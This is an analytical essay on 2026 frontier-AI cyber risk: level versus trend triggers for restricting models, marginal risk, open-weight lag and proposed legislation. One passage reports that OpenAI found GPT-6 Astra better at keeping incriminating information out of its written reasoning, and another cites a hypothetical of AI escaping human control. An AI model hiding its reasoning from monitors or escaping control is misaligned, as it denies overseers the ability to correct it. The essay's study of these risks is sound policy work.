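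### GPT-6 Astra: delayed, then released with limits

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. The evidence had come in "over the past few days", according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all uses in which Astra could act through tools.

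Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company said it slowed down partly because of Astra's possible rating and partly because of a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, so the pause is only partial evidence of how OpenAI applies its threshold.

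OpenAI's framework commits it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It halted some development and continued smaller training runs under the stricter rules. It restarted a large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra had met the threshold. This is consistent with the commitment if the stricter rules were adequate, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were.

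In the September announcement, OpenAI based the Critical rating largely on expert-led tests. Astra had built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. It had also combined several new flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. Gooding adds in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the human experts could not suggest ideas or direct the search. The browser attack first worked after 29 hours, but the test version lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The test would have been much weaker evidence about hardened targets without that second result.

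OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. In a set of tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At launch it helped users review and patch code but refused to write even a demonstration exploit. Only a small group of testers could use its advanced hacking functions at first. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders, and committed $1 billion to subsidise it.

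OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "a significant step up in cyber capabilities" and says in the same sentence that it meets the Critical threshold. The overview then explains what a Critical model can do and gives that as the reason for stronger protections.

### What would each test have advised?

The table compares these decisions with the two tests. For the level test, it uses each company's own judgement of what was dangerous. For the jump test, it sets J at 6 months and uses the trend line that Epoch AI fitted in June.

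| Model | Stated ground | Evidence cited | Action | Level test | Jump test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | Level | Passed all three warning tests | Released with new safeguards | Add safeguards | Probably no restriction, as two of three scores barely moved |
| Mythos Preview, April | Both | Zero-days in major systems; a "leap" over Opus 4.6 | Withheld except from selected defenders | Withhold until safeguards are ready | Restrict: about 7 months ahead |
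| GPT-5.5, April | Level | Strong test results, but no full exploit of hardened software | Released with expanded safeguards | Release with safeguards | No restriction: about 3 months ahead |
| Fable 5, June | Level | Same class as Mythos Preview; safeguards withstood most testing | Released with classifiers | Release if safeguards hold | No restriction: about 5 months ahead |
| Astra, September | Both | Working exploits for a hardened browser and operating system; a "significant step up" | Delayed, then released with limits | Delay until safeguards are ready | Restrict: about 10 months ahead |

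Mythos Preview and Astra warranted a restriction under both tests, so those decisions don't show which test the companies were following. The other three decisions do, because in each case the company added safeguards even though the jump test would have allowed an ordinary release. People argued mostly about Mythos Preview, where the choice of test made the least difference.

The jump test's results are sensitive to its assumptions. If J were 3 months, Fable 5 would also qualify for restriction, and GPT-5.5 would be borderline. If Epoch AI redrew its line to include the spring models, Astra's lead would shrink. No company could have used this version of the test in April, because the line didn't exist yet.

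### Did the talk of a leap change what the companies did?

Surprise probably affected how long the companies waited. OpenAI had predicted that a model would soon reach High, and it released GPT-5.3-Codex without delay. It seems to have been less ready for Astra, which it held back for weeks while it strengthened its protections. Anthropic took two months to build safeguards it trusted for models like Mythos Preview. The pattern is rough, because a Critical model needs stronger safeguards than a High one, and Astra might have taken longer even if OpenAI had expected it.

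The word "leap" seems to have had very little effect on these decisions. By June, Anthropic was justifying its safeguards by saying that Mythos-class models had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". The page for its November model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives a similar reason, that such models are "advanced enough" for people to misuse them in cyberattacks. Anthropic still offers Mythos models only to organisations it has vetted.

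By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher Cyber-ECI score than Mythos Preview. Anthropic had made access easier by then, with three tiers, but security teams still had to apply before they could use Opus 5.5's advanced hacking abilities. If the leap in ability had been the real reason for the restriction, Anthropic should have lifted it once that ability became normal.

### Was it marketing?

People have often suspected AI companies of using warnings as advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is very capable. Fable 5's release seemed to support this suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had found no existing safeguards sufficient, then sold a public version less than three months later. Fable 5 also cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

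In April, Logan Graham of Anthropic responded to talk of hype by telling Axios that the company had never formally planned to make Mythos Preview generally available. He said that it had tried the model internally and with a small group, and that their feedback was "overwhelmingly clear". This makes the restriction look less like a stunt, but it also weakens Fox's argument that Anthropic wouldn't have given up so much revenue for publicity, because the company would have given up less if it had never planned a general release. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power for a wide release. In June it limited subscribers' use of the cheaper Fable 5 for that reason, though it hadn't mentioned capacity in April.

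Anthropic's better answer was to publish evidence that outsiders could check. It described some flaws that maintainers had already patched. For others, it published a cryptographic hash of a written description, which is a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal what it says. When Anthropic releases the full description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written the description by April. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview could find serious flaws but no evidence that older models couldn't, so it supports the claim about level much better than the claim about a leap.

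Some security experts outside Anthropic took the warning seriously. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called Project Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The journalist sought outside opinions partly because his fiancé works at Anthropic. Stamos also has some stake in the matter, since he works for a security company, and fear of hacking is good for its business.

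OpenAI said that it announced Astra's possible rating early to be transparent with the public and safety researchers. The announcements also gave Astra a month of publicity before its launch. But OpenAI also accepted commercial disadvantages. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and customers got a model that refused some legitimate security work. It also published results that were bad for sales, such as that Astra was better than Sol at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning. The outside tests by AISI and Irregular are better evidence than OpenAI's conduct on whether the Critical rating was right.

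Dramatic claims can also hurt the company that makes them. WinBuzzer's *U.S. Order Forces Anthropic to Suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's publicity for Mythos Preview gave the government an argument for the June order. That is speculation, because the government didn't explain its reasons to Anthropic. The order kept the company's two best models off the market until July, when Anthropic began restoring access, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026).

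## Does the level still matter once rival models reach it?

Since November 2026, anyone has been able to download a model that attacks simulated networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Restricting a model protects people only from attacks that criminals couldn't carry out with other tools. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what attackers could already cause with other available tools.

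*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess marginal risk that accounts for existing defences as well as existing tools. For example, an email filter may stop a phishing message whether a person or an AI wrote it, so a model that writes such messages adds less risk than it seems to.

A model's marginal risk depends on what else an attacker can get, so it differs from both the model's level and its break from trend. Mythos Preview's score of 165 on the Cyber-ECI is a level, and its seven-month lead compares that score with a trend line. The model scored 8 points above GPT-5.4, which came out in March, but only 3 points above GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. If attackers could use GPT-5.5 freely, they would have had much less to gain from Mythos Preview at the end of April than at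 the start, even though Mythos Preview was no weaker.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends judging hacking by marginal risk, since cyberattacks happen without AI too. It adds that the increase should be measured as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Measuring an increase still requires choosing a baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list four options: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

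The choice determines whether a marginal test is really a separate test. Like Amazon's threshold, such a test depends on c − b, the model's lead over the best tool in the baseline. If the largest lead a developer will accept is U, a model fails when

c − b > U

If the developer fixes b at the best tool of 2023, the marginal test becomes c > b + U, which is a level test with L = b + U. The marginal test gives different answers from that level test only if b rises as new tools appear. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use.

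### If GPT-5.5 was safe to release

The parity argument against Anthropic's decision is that GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview, OpenAI released it, and no catastrophe followed. AISI's early results seemed to support the claim that the models matched. *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*, from gentic news, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. However, AISI had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

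OpenAI also had safeguards ready for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had none that it trusted for Mythos Preview. The months after GPT-5.5's release suggest that Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview with similar safeguards, roughly as it did with Fable 5 in June. But because GPT-5.5 had safeguards, those months don't show what would have happened if anyone could have used Mythos Preview's full ability.

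Even for GPT-5.5, a few quiet months are weak evidence. Suppose a release causes one catastrophic attack a year on average, at random times. GPT-5.5 had been available for seven weeks when Epoch AI discussed the parity argument in June. The chance of getting through seven weeks without a catastrophe would be

e^(−7/52) ≈ 0.87,

so a very dangerous model would probably have looked harmless at that point. Epoch AI itself thought that if Mythos-class abilities became widely available, people would need to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

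Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, made a bolder version of the argument in the autumn. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April for anyone to download. His evidence was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which he thought had reached the same level. It had been available for over a month with little public sign of harm.

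"Black October" followed, a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in popular software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, a follow-up at the end of the month, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

GLM-5.3 was a weaker test than Lambert thought, because it scored 5 points below Mythos Preview on the Cyber-ECI. But Black October doesn't refute him, because it was a disclosure rather than an attack. He had always accepted that a leak would clearly increase the number of incidents, but he expected "an acceleration" rather than "a step change in risk". On the level view, preventing an acceleration can be reason enough for a restriction.

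### How quickly open-weight models follow

Open-weight models make the comparison simpler, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the model back. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put their lag behind the frontier at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open model AISI had tested, GLM-5.2, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on individual hacking tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks.

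Open models were also much cheaper, which adds to their marginal risk even if they add no new capabilities. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both solved every time.

Later that month, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

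ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 didn't complete an exploit for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models completed 20 on average. Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. No model had done that before Mythos Preview in April.

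Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, read these results as evidence of a real but narrowing gap. They note that the institutes had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the comparison wasn't with the versions people can normally use. The gap is therefore a poor measure of Kimi K3's marginal risk. Kimi K3 is much weaker at hacking, but its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal blocked by Anthropic's classifiers could still gain a lot from it.

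The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes matching an open model's safeguards to its capability relative to the best closed models. This proposal has the same problem, because an open model can be far behind those models and still be the most capable one that will help an attacker.

By October, GLM-5.3 had reached 160 on the Cyber-ECI, between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. That put it 6 to 7 months behind, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in November that, in a controlled test, the model also built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each, working out the attacks from fixes that hadn't yet reached users. One exploit let a web page copy files from a visitor's computer, although Lambert notes that a real attacker would still have to set up such a page and get people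 to visit it.

Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and said it had reduced the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model's hacking ability was still strong. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models performed similarly on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Neither completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held".

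| Test | Open model | Similar closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July: separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July: simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October: Cyber-ECI | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December: new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months, from release dates |

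The rows don't show whether the lag grew or shrank between July and December, because the evaluators used different tests and counted the lag differently. AISI's July figures count the time from one release to the other, while Epoch AI counted back from October. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows how much the counting method can matter. On a general index of AI ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed.

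### Is a head start of a few months worth having?

Some people conclude from this lag that restricting closed models soon becomes pointless, since attackers will have an equivalent within months. AISI concludes that the lag gives defenders time to prepare, because they can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards.

Restricting a model at the level of Mythos 5 has protected much less since November. But no open model is known to match GPT-6 Astra, so restricting it still keeps some capability from attackers. Each restriction loses most of its value after a few months, but a developer that keeps restricting its newest models can keep attackers a few months behind, as long as no rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards.

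That time helps only if defenders use it. In Verizon's study, organisations typically took 43 days to fix a known flaw, which is less than a third of the five months, so an organisation that learned of a flaw early could usually fix it in time. Volunteers who maintain open-source software had more trouble. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them were still unpatched two days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released.

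### A baseline that moves

Comparing each release only with the best model already available lets small increases in risk add up, as does the argument that earlier models did no harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that these increases could eventually lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology.

Having several developers speeds this up, as the blog post *marginal risk is bs* points out. Suppose ten companies each release one model a month, and each release raises the expected damage from hacking by 1% over the release before it. After a year there have been 120 releases, and the expected damage has grown by a factor of

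1.01¹²⁰ ≈ 3.3.

The total has more than tripled, but no company ever added more than 1% at a time. A rule allowing each company 1% a month would not have prevented this, because nobody was limiting the total.

Marginal risk can also be small when the total risk is very large. A commenter on the post gave a hypothetical example about AI that escapes human control. Each developer has an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to cause a disaster, and the first such system has a 90% chance of being unsafe. With two developers the chance of disaster is 86.4%, and with three it is 89.3%. The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points, even though it is as reckless as the other two.

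Something similar can happen with hacking. If ten companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would barely reduce the risk, even though withdrawing all ten might remove most of it.

A company can withdraw access to a closed model if the total risk turns out to be too high, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against the previous one.

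Harm doesn't have to increase as the baseline of ability rises. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. But a developer would have to check that defences had improved, and it can't do that by comparing its model with a rival's.

### When one developer keeps to a fixed level

A fixed level has its own drawback, because it can restrict one developer without making anyone safer. Suppose L is 100 and a rival already offers a model that scores 101 with no safeguards. If a careful company withholds its own 101-point model, it deprives defenders of a useful tool, while attackers use the rival's.

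Some developers have written this reasoning into their policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen companies with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Under OpenAI's policy, a rival's release could justify weaker safeguards, within the limits described earlier. Williams and colleagues accept that this approach seems reasonable at first, since safeguards take time and money and may achieve little if an equivalent model without them exists.

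To use the argument honestly, though, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. All three are difficult to establish. In April, many people misjudged relative capability when they compared GPT-5.5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. A company also can't see all of a rival's safeguards from outside.

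Total risk may rise even if the company gets the first two right. More people will have access to a dangerous model, and some of them would never have gone looking for the rival's. Attackers could also combine two models with different strengths to do things neither model could do alone.

These objections are weaker when the rival is an open-weight model, because anyone can test it and everyone knows that users can remove its safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore a better reason to relax restrictions on models at Mythos 5's level than GPT-5.5 was to release Mythos Preview. Even so, a closed model's developer can watch for misuse and ban attackers, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy.

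Williams and colleagues also worry about a chain reaction, in which one company weakens its safeguards and many others cite it as a reason to do the same. European transport regulation uses comparisons too, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. A company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival's are weaker instead takes the less careful company as its standard.

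## How could a trigger use both level and trend?

A policy can use the level of capability to decide whether a model needs safeguards, and the trend to decide when the developer should start building them and how often it should test. The developer would then have time to prepare for a sudden break from the trend, but couldn't release a dangerous model without safeguards just because progress had been smooth.

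### When to start preparing

Take the earlier danger level of 100 and a trend of 2 points a month, and suppose that safeguards take 5 months to build. If progress is smooth, scores will rise by 10 points during that time, so work has to start when a model scores

100 − (2 × 5) = 90.

This is an alert level. Reaching it commits the developer to start work but doesn't restrict the model.

Now suppose that a model may arrive 7 months ahead of trend, as Mythos Preview did by Epoch AI's estimate. It would score 14 points more than the line predicted, so the developer has to start earlier, at

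100 − 2 × (5 + 7) = 76.

If the latest model scores 88 and the alert is set at 90, the developer expects to wait another month before starting work on safeguards. If next month's model arrives 7 months ahead of trend, it scores 104 instead of 90, and its safeguards are still 5 months away. With the alert at 76, work would have begun six months ago, when the trend passed 76, and finished a month ago.

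The lower alert will often be a false alarm. If no jump comes, the safeguards will be ready when models score 86, seven months before anyone needs them. But preparing too early harms a developer much less than withholding a model harms defenders, so it makes sense to prepare even though a jump may never come.

Where to set the alert also depends on how often the developer tests. With tests every three months, it could learn three months late that a model had passed 76. To allow for that delay, it can test more often or lower the alert by another 6 points, to 70. If the trend were 4 points a month, the score could rise 12 points during the same delay.

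The trend estimate may be wrong. If scores actually rise by 4 points a month, an alert at 90 gives only two and a half months' warning, while an alert at 76 gives six if there is no jump. The likely size of a jump is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated Mythos Preview's lead at 3 to 13 months, which would put the alert anywhere from 84 down to 64. These errors can make preparation early or late, but a model that scores 100 needs safeguards regardless of when preparation starts.

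### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a similar two-stage scheme. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line marks a concrete threat scenario that could lead to it. A developer can release a model below the yellow line as usual and keep monitoring it. Past the yellow line, the model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Past the red line, the developer has to suspend development, deployment or both. A false alarm at the yellow line would therefore burden the developer more than one at 76, where the developer only has to prepare.

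The laboratory tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. None crossed the yellow line for hacking, but safety scores in this area gradually worsened with newer models.

The next edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covered 13 models available by the end of January. It added 17 scenarios to the test of complete attacks, for a total of 32. On capture-the-flag tasks, models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering, and they rarely recovered from a first mistake.

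Two months later, Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack. Part of the problem was that the February edition included Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. Warnings will come late if early-warning tests leave out the strongest models.

Liu and colleagues gave fast progress as a reason to test often. They cited METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months, roughly the time between the two editions' cut-off dates. AISI's February estimate for hacking was faster, at one doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length of hacking tasks models can complete would have grown about 2.7 times between the editions. The thresholds can stay fixed, but the testing schedule should follow the trend for the skill in question.

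### Graduated floors

Hacking ability develops in stages, and two thresholds may not be enough to cover them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a series of floors, minimum thresholds that all companies would share, though any company could set stricter ones. The floors range from helping with multi-step operations, to finding flaws without human help, to carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets.

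A model would reach the lowest floor if it completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, at a rate testers could distinguish from zero. All testers would use the same software and the same limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and would fix the number of attempts in advance.

Anterola and colleagues chose zero because people could argue endlessly over a figure such as 5%, and because no model from before 2026 had completed the range. A first completion is weak evidence of a break from trend but much better evidence of level. Under this rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would both have had to add safeguards in April, whether or not either model was ahead of trend.

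The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. But with the usual 95% interval, a single completion always meets this requirement. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives an interval from about 0.25% to 45%. Kimi K3, which finished the range once in ten attempts, would presumably have reached the floor.

That would be a false alarm only if such rare successes are harmless. Testers who wanted to rule out very low success rates could require the lower end to be above 5%, which takes three successes in ten. But the floor may be more likely to miss a capable model. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row with probability

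0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Testers would need about 45 attempts to bring that down to 10%.

Saturated tests are a problem for the higher floors. To measure finding and exploiting flaws, Anterola and colleagues chose CyberGym's full set of tasks, citing a success rate of only about 20% for the best models. That figure came from the original 2025 paper, and Mythos Preview had scored 83.1% on CyberGym by April. They set aside a similar score for GPT-5.5 because it came from OpenAI's own test set-up. CyberGym is also a poor test of finding flaws.

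The proposal's evidence from real software is better. TitanCA, a system of AI agents, found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source projects. The proposal concludes that AI had already reached the middle floor for that kind of software. The top floor still lacks a suitable test, because The Last Ones, which the proposal also uses for complete attacks, isn't a hardened network.

Saturation is less of a problem for the lowest floor. A model that has completed The Last Ones has reached that floor, even if later models complete the range nearly every time.

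### Estimating the added harm

Anterola and colleagues also estimate how much harm a model would add. For each kind of attack,

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

They assume that criminals would make 50,000 ransomware attacks a year on large companies without AI, that half would succeed, and that each success would cost $4 million. A public model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts. For the success rate of these extra attempts they use 60%, because the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The added harm is

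5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

Adding up ten kinds of attack gives $67.9 billion. They then adjust this total for who can use the model.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | $0.32 billion |
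| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

The comparison figure is $1 billion, the amount of damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's law. To keep estimated damage below that, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. The comparison is rough because the law refers to a single incident, while the estimates are yearly totals.

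The model shows that the same ability can need very different safeguards depending on who can use it. Its dollar figures are much less reliable, because Anterola and colleagues chose the adjustments for access without measurements and counted no benefit to defenders. The total also scales with their estimate of all current cybercrime, which is $500 billion a year with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

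Success on a simulated network may also be a bad guide to success against real companies. Multiplying separate estimates for each stage of an attack gives a success rate of 8.4% instead of 60%. Using that rate would cut the estimated added harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

Most of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and other common attacks, so it doesn't depend on the range results. By the same method, a model that never completed the range would still add about $49.9 billion, roughly fifty times the reference amount. The harm model therefore doesn't justify putting the lowest floor at the first completion rather than well below it. Anterola and colleagues accept that the floor doesn't rest on the dollar figures, and they would keep it even if those changed.

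The floors also don't determine whether a company may release a model, because someone would still have to assess the model's safeguards, including how often people jailbreak it or get past identity checks. No official body can yet demand that evidence for a shared floor.

### Combining the evidence

Jackson and colleagues would use the Bayesian networks mentioned earlier to combine several kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. They think benchmarks alone miss too much of how attackers use AI. In early 2025, when no model could complete The Last Ones, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month.

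They illustrate the method with phishing, where AI affects how convincing the messages are, how well they fit the victim and how many an attacker can send. They aim to make each of these measurable and update the overall estimate as evidence comes in. They don't propose a specific threshold.

A network of this kind could use the trend as its starting estimate. Suppose that a dangerous model passes a certain test 80% of the time and a harmless one passes 10% of the time. If the trend suggests a 20% chance that the next model is dangerous, and the model fails the test, the chance drops to about 5%. If the trend suggested 60%, the same failure leaves a chance of

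(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 25%.

A developer should be slower to trust a reassuring test result when the trend suggests the model is close to the danger level. This uses the trend to help estimate the model's level, not as a substitute for it.

However, a bad forecast would make the network underestimate a real jump in capability until testers gathered more evidence. If the trend wrongly suggested only a 5% chance that a model was dangerous, the network would raise that estimate to only 30% after the model passed the test.

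### Limiting the rate of progress

Some rules apply to the trend itself. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that a company crosses when AI makes its progress at least five times as fast as a baseline for at least three months. Mythos Preview scored 16 points more on Anthropic's general index than Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is about 43.6 points a year, or about 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4 for earlier Claude models. Mythos Preview is therefore below the threshold for automated research, though it reaches the same proposal's lowest floor for hacking.

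Measuring the baseline over a fixed period ensures that redrawing the trend line can't hide a steady acceleration. A company could still stay under the limit by delaying a release, which spreads the same gain over more months.

The draft SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan US bill, would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). CAISI could also limit the inputs to development and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

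A jump test is triggered after a model has beaten the trend, whereas this power would let the government set the rate of progress. From a score of 88, models reach 100 in 6 months at 2 points a month and in 12 months at 1 point a month. The extra 6 months would be enough to build safeguards that take 5 months. But models would eventually reach the danger level, so the government would still need a rule for what happens then. The draft's rule is that models would have to meet government safety standards and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

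A limit on the rate of improvement would be hard to apply, because a one-point gain may not represent the same improvement everywhere on an index. Computing power is easier to measure, but more efficient algorithms can improve a model without more computing power.

Limits on American models might also not slow foreign developers. Suppose American models gain 1 point a month under a limit, while Chinese open-weight models start 10 points behind and keep gaining 2 points a month. The gap would close in ten months, and defenders would lose their head start.

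Hashim and colleagues thought timing was the bill's biggest problem, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At AISI's February rate, models' time horizon for hacking would grow about fourteenfold in that time. But the emergency power to stop a model would apply almost immediately. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) describes it as a power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which is a condition about level.

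### Who chooses the numbers?

A developer that sets its own alert has an incentive to set it late. If it assumes that safeguards take two months to build rather than five, and that no jump will come, the alert moves from 76 to 96. If the developer had to publish those assumptions in advance, outsiders could challenge them and compare them with experience. For example, Anthropic took about two months to add the safeguards for Fable 5.

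Companies also try to influence the law. Anthropic drafted a bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). These thresholds resemble California's. The word "imminent" matters more, because it means the government couldn't block a model just for reaching an alert level.

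Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft put Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety and arguably made dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview though no rule required it to, but it wrote this draft for every developer, including those that wouldn't do the same.

A coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Independent testers are less likely to choose a convenient number, but AISI and Irregular still depend on developers for access. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. This would make it harder for a company to postpone a bad result by delaying a launch.
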